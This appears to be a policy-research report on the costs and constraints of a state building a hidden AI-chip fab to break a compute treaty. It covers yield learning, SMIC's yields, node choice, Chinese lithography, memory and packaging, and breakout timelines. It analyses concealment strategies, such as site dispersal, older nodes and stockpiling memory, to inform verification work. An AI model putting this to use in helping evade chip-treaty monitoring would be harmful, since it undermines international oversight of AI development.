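Each round also takes longer if teams can't talk freely or the toolmakers' engineers can't help to trace a fault.

Machine learning could in principle reduce the number of wafers needed by choosing better experiments. In a simulation that researchers at Lam Research published in 2023, engineers and algorithms tried to tune an etching step as cheaply as possible. The cheapest approach, in which an expert did the early tuning and an algorithm did the rest, cost about half as much as the expert working alone. But this was one simulated step, and a real process has hundreds of steps that affect each other. There seems to be no published comparison in which machine learning helped a whole fab reach a given yield with fewer wafers. A small secret fab would also have less data to train on, unless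 the state could supply some from its open fabs.

### What the studies of learning found

Economists usually measure learning by how much the cost of a chip falls each time total past output doubles. The industry's traditional figure was 28%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traced it through a government report to a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 study that compared average prices with total output.

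"Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry" (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimates how much chip makers' costs fell with experience, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms and average prices for seven generations of memory chip between 1974 and 1992. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. Costs fell by 10 to 27% with each doubling of cumulative output, depending on the generation, and by 20% on average. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one, and it made little difference whether the competitor was in the same country. Experience with one generation of chip helped little with the next.

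By Irwin and Klenow's estimates, a firm got more of its total experience from others than from its own production, because the rest of the industry had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm. A hidden fab that learned nothing from others would have less than half the experience of an open competitor with the same output, and at a 20% learning rate its costs would be at least 25% higher. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge spread. If it travelled with engineers changing jobs, a state could hire some of them, but knowledge from suppliers or joint ventures would be harder to replace.

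One weakness of price studies like this is that total output and time rise together. According to Irwin and Klenow, an earlier study by Gruber found no significant learning for memory chips once he accounted for current output and time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also used memory-chip data, found that estimates of learning fall when the model allows for firms making several products. It also found that learning is fastest early in a product's life, which is when a hidden fab would be least able to learn.

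*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2004 to 2019 that covers processors as well as memory. The working paper's February 2026 revision estimates a learning rate of around 22%. Much of the learning stayed within one manufacturer and one technology, but some carried over to the manufacturer's other technologies, and a lot crossed borders. The estimated learning was much smaller without the cross-border part.

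They suggest that this knowledge travels through customers, suppliers and people who deal with manufacturers in several countries, though their data can't confirm it. They add that firms can choose to withhold the knowledge. They found no country other than the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A secret fab can't have ordinary relationships with foreign customers and suppliers, so it would miss some of this knowledge even if its host country were not under export controls.

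The studies based on prices don't show what happens inside a factory. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, could study this because chipmakers gave them confidential data for a project that compared fabs around the world. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) examines how defects declined after fabs introduced new processes. It concludes that learning came from deliberate work to improve yields and was not just a by-product of making more wafers. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996), which presents an earlier version of the same analysis, reports that a fab could reduce its defects faster at the same volume by assigning more engineers to experiments.

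A small hidden fab could make up for some of the disadvantage of processing fewer wafers by using more engineers. But Hatch and Mowery found that a new process slowed the improvement of older ones in the same fab by taking engineers away from them. A state that moved its best engineers to a secret site would probably see its open fabs improve more slowly.

Fabs also did better when they developed a process in a dedicated facility on the same site as the factory that would use it, and when the two had identical equipment. Hatch and Mowery explain that some of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it, so it is lost when the process moves to another site. A hidden fab would usually be far from the development site, and if it bought its tools second-hand, it might not be able to match the equipment there.

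Appleyard and colleagues describe one company that was good at transferring processes between fabs. It aimed to reach a defect density of 0.2 at its development fab before moving a process to volume production, and then expected the new fab's yield to come within 1% of the old one's. During the move, both fabs partly processed more than 200 test wafers to check that their results matched. Like the other companies in the study, it also sent people back and forth. Written instructions often left out failed experiments, which might be recorded only in one engineer's notebook or memory. The researchers concluded that hiring another firm's best engineers might be necessary to reproduce a process but was not enough.

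Fabs that started with many defects often found it hard to catch up, especially with the most advanced processes of the time, but at least one did. Among eight processes for 4-megabit memory chips, one began so badly that each good chip cost up to $1,466 more than at the best fab in the sample, when the average cost of a chip before yield losses was $15. By the 11th month, it had the best yield of the eight. A bad start can therefore be overcome, though this company had an established business and nothing to hide.

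### The reference fab against one a quarter of its size

At a learning rate L, the cost of a working die changes with experience as follows:

cost ratio = (1 − L)^(number of doublings between the two fabs)

The reference fab processes 60,000 wafers during its 12-month ramp-up. A fab a quarter of its size processes 15,000, so it is two doublings of cumulative output behind. Irwin and Klenow found that cost fell by an average of 20% with each doubling. At that rate, each working die from the smaller fab costs 1 ÷ 0.8², or 1.56, times as much. A small site's higher tool and staff costs add to this.

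If a wafer costs the same to process at both fabs, the whole difference must come from yield. The small fab would then have a yield of 35% when the reference fab reaches 55%. The table gives the corresponding yields for other learning rates, with the defect density that would produce each one.

| Learning rate | Where it comes from | Extra cost per working die | Yield of the small fab | Defect density of the small fab |
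|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Irwin and Klenow, lowest | 23% | 44% | 0.14 |
| 20% | Irwin and Klenow, average | 56% | 35% | 0.17 |
| 22% | Goldberg and colleagues | 64% | 33% | 0.18 |
| 27% | Irwin and Klenow, highest | 88% | 29% | 0.21 |

At the 20% rate, the small fab makes about 79,000 working dies a month at full capacity. A quarter of the reference fab's output would be 123,000, and the small fab makes 36% less than that because its yield is lower. It would need 30 months after its first wafers to process a total of 60,000, 18 months longer than the reference fab.

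These figures are probably too pessimistic because they treat every cost reduction as an improvement in yield, though faster machines and better scheduling also reduce costs. The assumption has some basis, since Irwin and Klenow quote an estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982. If Hatch and Mowery are right that engineers matter as well as volume, a small fab with a large engineering team would fall less far behind.

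Four quarter-size sites would do better than one if they shared what they learned. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who said that their plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared results and adopted each other's improvements almost immediately. They also quote Kimura, who studied the Japanese industry and thought that learning was only partly transferable because yields depended on conditions at each plant. Irwin and Klenow had no plant-level data, so they couldn't test either view.

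If four sites learned from each other only as well as rival firms do, each wafer made elsewhere would add as much experience as 0.3 of a wafer made on site. After a year, each site would have the equivalent of 28,500 wafers of experience and a yield of about 43%. The four together would make 21% fewer working dies than the reference fab. Perfect sharing would remove the loss, but it would require constant contact between sites that are supposed to look unrelated.

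The state's experience making chips may matter more than the size of its hidden fab. Suppose its open fabs have already processed a million 7 nm wafers and all that experience transfers to the hidden fab. Each working die would then cost only about 1% more from a quarter-size fab than from a full-size one. But if each of those wafers were worth only 0.3 of a wafer processed in the hidden fab, a working die from even a full-size hidden fab would cost 42% more than one from an open fab that inherited all the experience, and yield would be 39% instead of 55%. TSMC's fab in Arizona shows that a company can transfer nearly all its experience when it can send as many engineers as it likes. A state without a 7 nm fab of its own would have little experience to transfer and would probably do much worse.

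### Underground air and vibration

In a fab hidden in a cavern, the loss of learning would probably reduce yield more than dust, damp or shaking, although the evidence for this is indirect. Semiconductor Digest describes a Berkeley finding that, for both memory and logic chips, fabs that most emphasized strict process control tended to have higher yields than those that concentrated on reducing particles. Appleyard and colleagues also report that steps that drift outside their limits cause more trouble in new processes than in mature ones. A new underground fab would have this problem whatever its air was like.

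An underground fab also cleans its own air, and modern fabs carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes. The incoming air at the Swiss mountain site was cleaner than the air outside, and much of the remaining dust in any fab comes from the machines. If air and vibration cause a fifth of the reference fab's defects, and going underground doubles the number of those defects, the defect density would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 and the yield would fall from 55% to 49%. Lost learning reduced the yield of the quarter-size fab to 35%.

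Some evidence suggests that contamination is a serious problem. Bohn lists particles from the surroundings and from machines as usually a major cause of yield loss, and *Test Yield Models*, an online engineering reference, also names dust and equipment as the usual sources of small random defects. The Berkeley data are from the 1990s, when circuits were much coarser, so a particle that was harmless then might now destroy a die. A single accident may be a greater risk than slightly dirty air. If a ventilation shaft failed and let smoke or damp into the cleanroom, the fab could lose weeks of unfinished wafers. Good engineering can prevent most such failures, but a year of missed experiments is hard to make up, even with more money.

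### What SMIC's yields suggest

SMIC is the best available check on these numbers because it makes 7 nm chips without EUV machines and with limited help from toolmakers. But it doesn't publish its yields, and other people's claims about them are hard to compare.

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. It doesn't give the die size, which greatly affects the defect density that such a yield implies. Under the Poisson formula, a 20% yield on a phone chip of 1 square centimetre would mean 1.6 defects per square centimetre, which is very poor. On the reference die it would mean 0.27, which is poor but not disastrous.

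The two halves of the estimate are also hard to reconcile. If TSMC's yield were 55%, a 20% yield alone would make each of SMIC's working chips 2.75 times as expensive as TSMC's. The 40 to 50% premium therefore probably refers to the cost of a wafer, in which case a working chip would cost about four times as much.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call SMIC's 7 nm-class yields "poor" in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They blame an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as Huawei's Ascend AI chips. SMIC was using only a small share of its advanced capacity for Ascend dies because the smaller phone processors made more business sense.

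Their other estimates give a rough idea of the yield they had in mind. They expected SMIC to be able to make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which they put at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If the million is a year's output and the dies are about as large as the reference die, 9% of capacity would provide 4.4 million dies, and at least 23% of them would have to work. At 5% of capacity, the yield would have to be 41%. They called their yield estimates conservative and expected yield to improve as the process matured, so SMIC may well have passed these figures since.

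The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier, according to unnamed sources. The newer yield agrees with the upper figure, but it may not measure SMIC's process at all. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and was still relying on them in 2025. If the reported yield covered finished chips, it would partly reflect TSMC's silicon and the quality of Huawei's packaging.

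Yields of 20 to 41% on the reference die correspond to defect densities of 0.27 to 0.15, up to nearly three times the density assumed for the reference fab. The real density could be higher, since Huawei can presumably use some dies with faulty blocks switched off. SMIC's fabs are not hidden, so concealment does not explain these defect densities. A hidden fab with the same process would start from SMIC's yields and lose more. For instance, if an open fab's defect density were 0.2, its yield on the reference die would be 30%, and the 56% extra cost per working die at a quarter-size fab would correspond to a yield of about 19%.

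## Whether the penalties favour older nodes or smaller output

A state that found 7 nm too hard to run in secret could use an older, easier process or make fewer wafers. Either choice would reduce some of the penalties, but it would also reduce the computing power the state built the fab to get.

### What an older node saves

A 28 nm wafer goes through far fewer steps than a 7 nm wafer, mostly because of lithography. The most capable DUV machines, *immersion* machines, print through a thin layer of water and can print nearly every layer of a 28 nm chip in one exposure. Finer patterns need *multi-patterning*, in which the fab splits a layer's pattern across several exposures. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and without EUV its dozen or so finest layers each need two to four exposures. The example of moving wafers between two sites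 was based on only 60 rounds. At 80 rounds, breakage in transit would ruin about 15% of the wafers instead of 11%.

Fewer steps also speed up learning. Suppose a 28 nm wafer takes seven weeks to make and a 7 nm wafer takes three months. In the earlier example, where each round of fixes cut the defect density by 30%, a 28 nm fab would complete five rounds in its first year, compared with three at a 7 nm fab. Its defect density would fall from 0.3 to 0.05, while the 7 nm fab's would fall to 0.1.

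Published yields only partly support this. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes an AI chip made at 28 nm, assumes that 75% of its 520-square-millimetre dies would work. That implies a defect density of about 0.055 per square centimetre. But the paper calls 75% optimistic and gives a conservative range of 55 to 60%. That range implies a density of 0.10 to 0.115, no better than the reference fab's at 7 nm.

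The tools for an older node are also easier to get without foreign help. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before it came under export restrictions in 2022. YMTC is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

### Computing power per wafer

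Estimating how much computing power is lost by using an older node requires a figure for how much one die provides. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This ignores memory and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either. On this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100. It contains two dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each, according to the research institute Epoch AI, so a 7 nm-class die of the reference size would provide about 0.35 H100-equivalents. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 provides half an H100 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which is nearly the same per unit area.

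The table scales that figure to other nodes by transistor density. The densities come from the transistor counts and die sizes that Nvidia published for its largest chips at each node. The yield is 55% throughout, so the last column shows only the effect of the node.

| Process class | Million transistors per sq mm | Lithography | Cost per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
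| 28 nm | 13 | immersion DUV, mostly one exposure per layer | $4,500 | 3.5 |
| 14 nm | 26 | immersion DUV, two exposures for the finest layers | $6,000 | 6.8 |
| 7 nm | 66 | immersion DUV, up to four exposures for the finest layers | $8,500 | 17 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 98 | EUV for the finest layers, DUV for the rest | $18,500 | 26 |
| 5 nm without EUV | 98 | immersion DUV with still more exposures | $26,000–28,000 | 26 |

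Only the 28 nm wafer cost comes directly from a source, *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*. The 7 nm and 5 nm costs are estimates based on the assumption that wafer cost rises in proportion to the capital cost per wafer start at TSMC's plants in Kumamoto and Arizona. The 14 nm cost is a guess between the 28 nm and 7 nm costs. The 5 nm cost is probably too high because it reflects American construction prices.

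Scaling by density is also rough. The H100, made on a 5 nm-class process, provides about 0.74 H100-equivalents on 600 square millimetres, where the scaling predicts 0.52. Better design and faster circuits account for the difference. On the other hand, *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) describes a 7 nm design whose computing power per square millimetre is only 24% below that of Nvidia's B200, which is made on a newer node. However, the paper compares 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI, and estimates the performance of a chip that nobody had yet made.

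Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, probably at two or three plants, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A hidden fab without EUV could try to match them, but its computing power would cost more than at 7 nm. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that multi-patterning takes 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. At the 40 to 50% higher cost and 20% yield that they cite for SMIC, a 5 nm wafer would provide about nine H100-equivalents at roughly $2,900 each. A 7 nm wafer with a 30% yield would provide about the same number at $900 each. Even if both processes yielded 55%, computing power would cost twice as much at 5 nm without EUV as at 7 nm.

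The gain in density may also be smaller than the process names suggest. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and calls it a 7 nm process, while SemiAnalysis calls it about 6 nm. The next version, N+4, should reach 137 million, only about 20% more. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use, reaches 224 million. These are the maximum densities for each process, so they aren't comparable with the densities of the Nvidia chips in the table, which include a lot of less dense circuitry.

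### The floor-space test

Floor space is a reasonable first measure of how hard a fab is to hide, because it drives the volume of rock to excavate or the size of the cover building. The test for a node is

hidden floor space per unit of computing power = floor space per wafer ÷ computing power per good wafer

where the computing power of a good wafer is the number of dies × the yield × the H100-equivalents per die.

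There seem to be no published figures for floor space by node. The reference fab has 12,000 square metres of cleanroom for 10,000 wafer starts a month, or 1.2 square metres per monthly wafer start. The table uses assumed values of 0.6 at 28 nm and 0.8 at 14 nm, where fewer steps need fewer tools, and 1.7 at 5 nm without EUV. The 28 nm yield is the optimistic published figure, adjusted to the reference die, and the 14 nm yield is based on an assumed defect density of 0.075.

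| Process | Yield | H100-equivalents per wafer | Cleanroom per 1,000 H100-equivalents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 72% | 4.6 | 130 sq m |
| 14 nm | 64% | 7.9 | 100 sq m |
| 7 nm, reference fab | 55% | 17 | 70 sq m |
| 7 nm, poor yield | 30% | 9.5 | 130 sq m |
| 5 nm without EUV | 20% | 9.4 | 180 sq m |

The older node needs less floor space when

newer node's yield ÷ older node's yield < (newer floor ÷ older floor) × (older die's computing power ÷ newer die's)

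With these assumptions, 14 nm beats 7 nm if the 7 nm yield is below about 59% of the 14 nm yield, which means below 38%. The 28 nm node beats 7 nm if the 7 nm yield is below about 41% of the 28 nm yield, which means below 29%. Comparing wafer cost instead of floor space gives almost the same relative thresholds, 56% and 38%.

Estimates of SMIC's yield on large 7 nm-class dies range from 20 to 41%, mostly below the 14 nm threshold. A state with a similar process might well get more computing power from a given floor area at 14 nm than at 7 nm, though a state with a mature 7 nm process would not.

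If hiding the fab raises the cost of a working die by the same percentage at both nodes, secrecy doesn't change which node is the better choice. The older node gains only if the percentage increase is larger at the newer node. For example, secrecy might multiply the defect density by the same factor at every node, which would reduce yield more at the newer node because it starts with more defects. Even then, the factor would have to be more than three for either older node to be the better choice.

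Using dies with a few faulty blocks favours the newer node, because it has more such dies to rescue. If a die can tolerate two faulty blocks, as assumed earlier, 14 nm comes out ahead only once the 7 nm defect density passes about 0.29, compared with 0.16 without rescued dies. But the estimates of SMIC's yield may already include rescued dies, in which case its true defect density is higher than they suggest and 14 nm still comes out ahead.

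Huawei kept the newer process and shrank its dies, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, going from the 910C's dies to the 950's would raise the share of working dies from 26% to 45%. A hidden fab could also keep a newer process and make smaller dies to improve its yield.

### Electricity and the hidden data centre

The floor-space test covers only the fab, but the chips also need a data centre to run in. If a treaty requires chips to be counted, that data centre has to be secret too.

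Newer nodes use less electricity for the same work, but the saving depends on the kind of work. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites measurements by Google engineers that compare 45 nm with 7 nm. The energy needed fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 for arithmetic, 1.3 to 2.4 for reading on-chip memory, and less than 2 for moving data along a wire. Much of an AI chip's work is moving data, so the electricity penalty of an old node is smaller than it would be for arithmetic alone. In tests for a particle physics experiment, *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) found that the two graphics chips made on Samsung's 8 nm process were the least efficient of ten. Most of the others used TSMC's 4 nm process.

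Nvidia rates the H100, made at 5 nm, at up to 700 watts. The A100, made at 7 nm, is rated at 400 watts and provides about 0.32 H100-equivalents. The V100, made in 2017 at 12 nm (14 nm class), is rated at 300 watts and provides about an eighth of an H100-equivalent. If servers, networking and cooling add 50% to the chips' power, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 105 megawatts at 5 nm, 190 at 7 nm and 360 at 14 nm class. Part of the difference comes from better chip design, so the effect of the node alone is probably smaller.

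The reference fab could make 100,000 H100-equivalents in under three weeks at full capacity. A month's output, about 173,000, would draw around 330 megawatts, more than five times as much as an advanced fab uses. So the data centre running the chips soon becomes the bigger thing to hide, and saving electricity matters more than saving cleanroom space.

This can be put in the same terms as the floor-space test by assuming that a data centre fits 5 kilowatts into each square metre, the fab's whole building covers 3.5 times the area of its cleanroom, and the fab runs at full output for two years.

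| | 7 nm at 30% yield | 14 nm at 64% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Fab building per H100-equivalent made | 0.019 sq m | 0.015 sq m |
| Data centre per H100-equivalent | 0.38 sq m | 0.71 sq m |

At these yields, using 14 nm saves 0.004 square metres at the fab but adds 0.33 at the data centre. A square metre of fab would have to be nearly 90 times as hard to hide as a square metre of data centre for the older node to be easier to hide overall. If design explains most of Nvidia's gains and 14 nm chips use only 30% more power than 7 nm ones, the ratio falls to about 30.

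A fab is probably harder to hide than a data centre of the same floor area. Data centres need only ordinary buildings and electrical equipment, and a state can spread them over many sites without the losses that come from splitting a fab. But spreading them has limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, concludes that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though it can't fully rule out hidden ones. An older node roughly doubles the power that must be hidden at each stage.

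The case for 28 nm or 14 nm therefore depends mainly on feasibility. A state might choose an older node because it can't run 7 nm at all, or because it can make the 28 nm tools itself without any foreign supplier knowing about them.

### When China could make its own lithography machines

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. A month earlier, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* had predicted the same technology for the mid-2030s. UBS expects it in two to five years, or about 2028 to 2031. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as production.

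The Information's report means that a company is building immersion DUV machines to deliver to customers. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), gives the plan as about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A source told Reuters that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Reuters named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, while Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) named Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The two reports probably describe the same effort, since Aishengna has taken in Yuliangsheng's team and the companies share an address. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, described this as a move towards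 limited commercial deployment.

Hartware reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines the year before and that some key Chinese components still come from Japan. Nobody outside the project seems to know how many wafers an hour the machine can print or how accurately it lines up one layer with the next. JP Morgan analysts told clients that building a handful of tools is different from building tools that work reliably over thousands of wafer runs.

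UBS's forecast concerns high-volume production, and it doubts that China will have EUV machines within ten years. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that UBS compared Chinese patents on light sources and lasers with ASML's and placed China at roughly ASML's 2004 level. Patents are weak evidence of how well a machine would run in a fab, and it's unclear from the public summaries whether UBS's date refers to machines good enough for 7 nm.

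The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the strictest test. It adds ASML's development times to Chinese starting dates to estimate when Chinese machines capable of 7 nm will enter large-scale commercial use.

- For the industry as a whole, 30 years passed between the first DUV research tool in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Counting from the founding of SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, in 2002 gives 2032. A shorter gap of 27 years, counted from SMEE's first DUV tool in 2011, gives 2038.
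- For individual machines, the forecast treats Yuliangsheng's 28 nm prototype of 2025 as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to build a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC had it in commercial use after 11. That gives 2033 to 2036.

The same methods put Chinese EUV for 5 nm chips between 2037 and 2044.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that one company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China already knows which approaches failed, it has recruited former ASML staff, and the state will pay for machines that no company would buy for commercial reasons. But Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic machines when they could get ASML's, and China's suppliers of lenses and light-sensitive coatings are less experienced than ASML's were. It is hard to say how far these disadvantages offset the advantages.

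The reports from July hardly contradict the forecast, which already noted that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027. They make a working 28 nm machine within a few years look more likely. They give very little information about 7 nm, where a layer printed in four exposures tolerates only much smaller errors.

A hidden fab doesn't need commercial production in any of these senses, because it needs only a few machines and can tolerate slow ones. The reference fab needs five scanners at ASML's speed. If a Chinese machine handled half as many wafers, the fab would need ten, which is half the number planned for production in 2027. If a 28 nm wafer takes a quarter as many immersion exposures as a 7 nm wafer, which is a guess, three such machines would be enough for 10,000 wafer starts a month at 28 nm.

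The scarcity of scanners is the best argument for the older node. On the same guess, each scanner at a 28 nm fab would support about as much computing power as one at the reference fab, and about twice as much as one at a 7 nm fab with a 30% yield. The state would still pay much more for electricity at 28 nm. With Chinese lithography, a hidden 28 nm fab looks possible before 2030, but a hidden 7 nm fab probably has to wait until the 2030s. Until then, a state that wants 7 nm would have to use ASML machines, which are scarcer and whose maker keeps records.

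ASML's immersion machines also cost more than the $50 million used in the dispersal example. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, puts the price at nearly $90 million. At that price, splitting the fab into four equal sites would raise its tool cost by 53% instead of 49%, not counting spares.

### Why a hidden fab would probably be small

The reference fab is already small by industry standards. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 80,000 by the end of 2027. But a state may still want to hide fewer tools and engineers and less floor space.

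The table shows the combined effect of a smaller fab's higher cost per wafer and slower yield improvement at 7 nm. It uses the same rates as earlier for both and assumes that the fab can draw only on its own experience.

| Wafer starts a month | Cleanroom | Scanners | Yield | H100-equivalents a month | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12,000 sq m | 5 | 55% | 173,000 | 1 |
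| 5,000 | 6,000 sq m | 3 | 44% | 69,000 | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 3,000 sq m | 2 | 35% | 28,000 | 2.9 |

With a quarter of the wafers, a fab produces about a sixth of the computing power, and each working die costs almost three times as much. The last column probably overstates the penalty, because some of the savings economists attribute to experience actually come from running a larger plant.

The smallest fab would make about 330,000 H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 880,000 in 2026, with the help of stockpiled and smuggled parts. So a fab that fits in a modest industrial building could still matter if it had enough memory for its chips.

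### Memory and packaging

The stacks of memory beside an AI processor are called *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. According to Epoch AI, HBM currently limits Huawei's output. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before export controls tightened in December 2024. That is enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expected it to run out in 2026. It expected Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM.

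Chinese HBM production is growing fast, mainly at CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM. The reference fab would produce about two million a year at full capacity, so it would need about twice Huawei's share of the national HBM supply. The half-size fab would need most of that share.

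By a rough calculation, the reference fab would need more than 80,000 memory wafers a month, over eight times as many wafers as it makes itself, so hiding the memory production as well would be a much larger project than hiding the fab alone. Epoch AI uses figures from SemiAnalysis in which CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 55,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2027 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Memory takes about five months to become a finished chip, so the chips finished in 2028 would use memory from an average of roughly 60,000 wafer starts a month. If 65% of those wafers went to Huawei, each H100-equivalent would take about half a memory wafer.

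The state could buy the memory instead, but enough for a year of the reference fab's output would cost around $6 billion, about as much as the top estimate for the whole fab. That assumes $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, and that two Ascend chips with 96 gigabytes each make up about one H100-equivalent.

A state short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could use ordinary low-power memory, which China makes in large quantities. Huawei's Ascend 950PR apparently does this, and Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. The chip moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the HBM version, so it is better suited to processing a model's prompt than to generating the answer. A state could also stockpile HBM before breaking the treaty, as Chinese firms did before the export controls, but a large stockpile with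 no matching chip production would be hard to explain.

Packaging is the other limit, because a bad joint can waste memory stacks as well as processor dies. IFP, an American think tank, lists advanced logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging as the three main inputs that AI chips compete for. A hidden buyer would be bidding in a market where, IFP reports, suppliers described all three as severely oversubscribed in 2026 and some customers offered to pay double to secure supply.

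An older node makes the packaging problem worse. For the same computing power, the state would have to make and package about two and a half times as many working dies at 14 nm as at 7 nm, and about five times as many at 28 nm. An older node wouldn't reduce the memory requirement either, because that depends more on computing power than on the number of dies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain covertly, which is a broader claim than saying that a fab would be hard to hide. The memory figures support the broader claim. They also mean that a state that hid a fab might have little use for a big one. With enough undeclared memory for 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, the state could run the reference fab less than a fifth of the time, or build one a quarter of the size and keep it nearly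 full.

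## What the penalties do to breakout estimates

A breakout estimate has to turn the delay, the lost capacity and the lower yield into one quantity, the computing power a state holds by a given date. The core of it is a running count of working chips:

good dies to date = the sum, over every month since the fab opened, of wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield

The count starts only when the fab opens, well after the decision to cheat. If wafer starts rise in a straight line during the ramp-up, the sum has a short form. With *C* as full monthly capacity, *r* as the length of the ramp-up and *t* as the months since opening,

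wafers to date = C × t² ÷ (2 × r) during the ramp-up, and C × (t − r ÷ 2) after it

The example compares the reference fab, which opens in month 24, with a hypothetical hidden fab that opens in month 36. Month 36 is between the earlier estimates for a good cover building (month 25, if the tools are ready) and a cavern (month 39). The hidden fab takes 24 months to ramp up, twice as long as the reference fab. It starts 5,000 wafers a month, about what would fit if a cover business took half the building. Its defect density is 0.2, within the range implied by SMIC's reported yields. Each fab's yield stays constant, at 55% for the reference fab and 30% for the hidden one.

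By month 48 the reference fab has been open for two years and has processed 180,000 wafers. At 90 dies a wafer and a 55% yield, it has made about 8.9 million good dies. The hidden fab is only halfway through its ramp-up and has made 0.4 million good dies from 15,000 wafers. By month 84 the reference fab has made 26.7 million good dies and the hidden fab 4.9 million.

At 0.35 H100-equivalents per die, the figure used earlier for a 7 nm die of this size, the comparison looks like this:

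| Months since the decision | Reference fab, H100-equivalents | Hidden fab, H100-equivalents | Hidden fab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.0 million | 0 | 0% |
| 48 | 3.1 million | 0.14 million | 5% |
| 60 | 5.2 million | 0.57 million | 11% |
| 84 | 9.3 million | 1.7 million | 18% |
| 120 | 15.6 million | 3.4 million | 22% |

The share keeps rising but never passes 27%, because the hidden fab has half the reference fab's capacity and a little over half its yield. The reference fab reaches 100,000 H100-equivalents in month 28 and the hidden fab in month 46, a delay of a year and a half. For a million, the months are 36 and 69, a delay of almost three years.

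### Which penalty matters most, and when

The next table removes one penalty at a time from the hidden fab and leaves the others in place.

| Change to the hidden fab | H100-equivalents by month 48 | By month 84 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142,000 | 1.7 million |
| Opens in month 24 | 569,000 | 2.3 million |
| 12-month ramp-up | 285,000 | 2.0 million |
| 10,000 wafer starts a month | 285,000 | 3.4 million |
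| Defect density of 0.1 | 259,000 | 3.1 million |

Opening a year earlier quadruples the hidden fab's output by month 48 but adds only a third by month 84. Doubling the capacity doubles the output by either date. Together, the late opening and slow ramp-up reduce the hidden fab's output by a factor of six by month 48 and a factor of 1.5 by month 84. The timing and capacity factors are equal in month 66. After that, the state would gain more from a bigger fab than from one that had opened on time.

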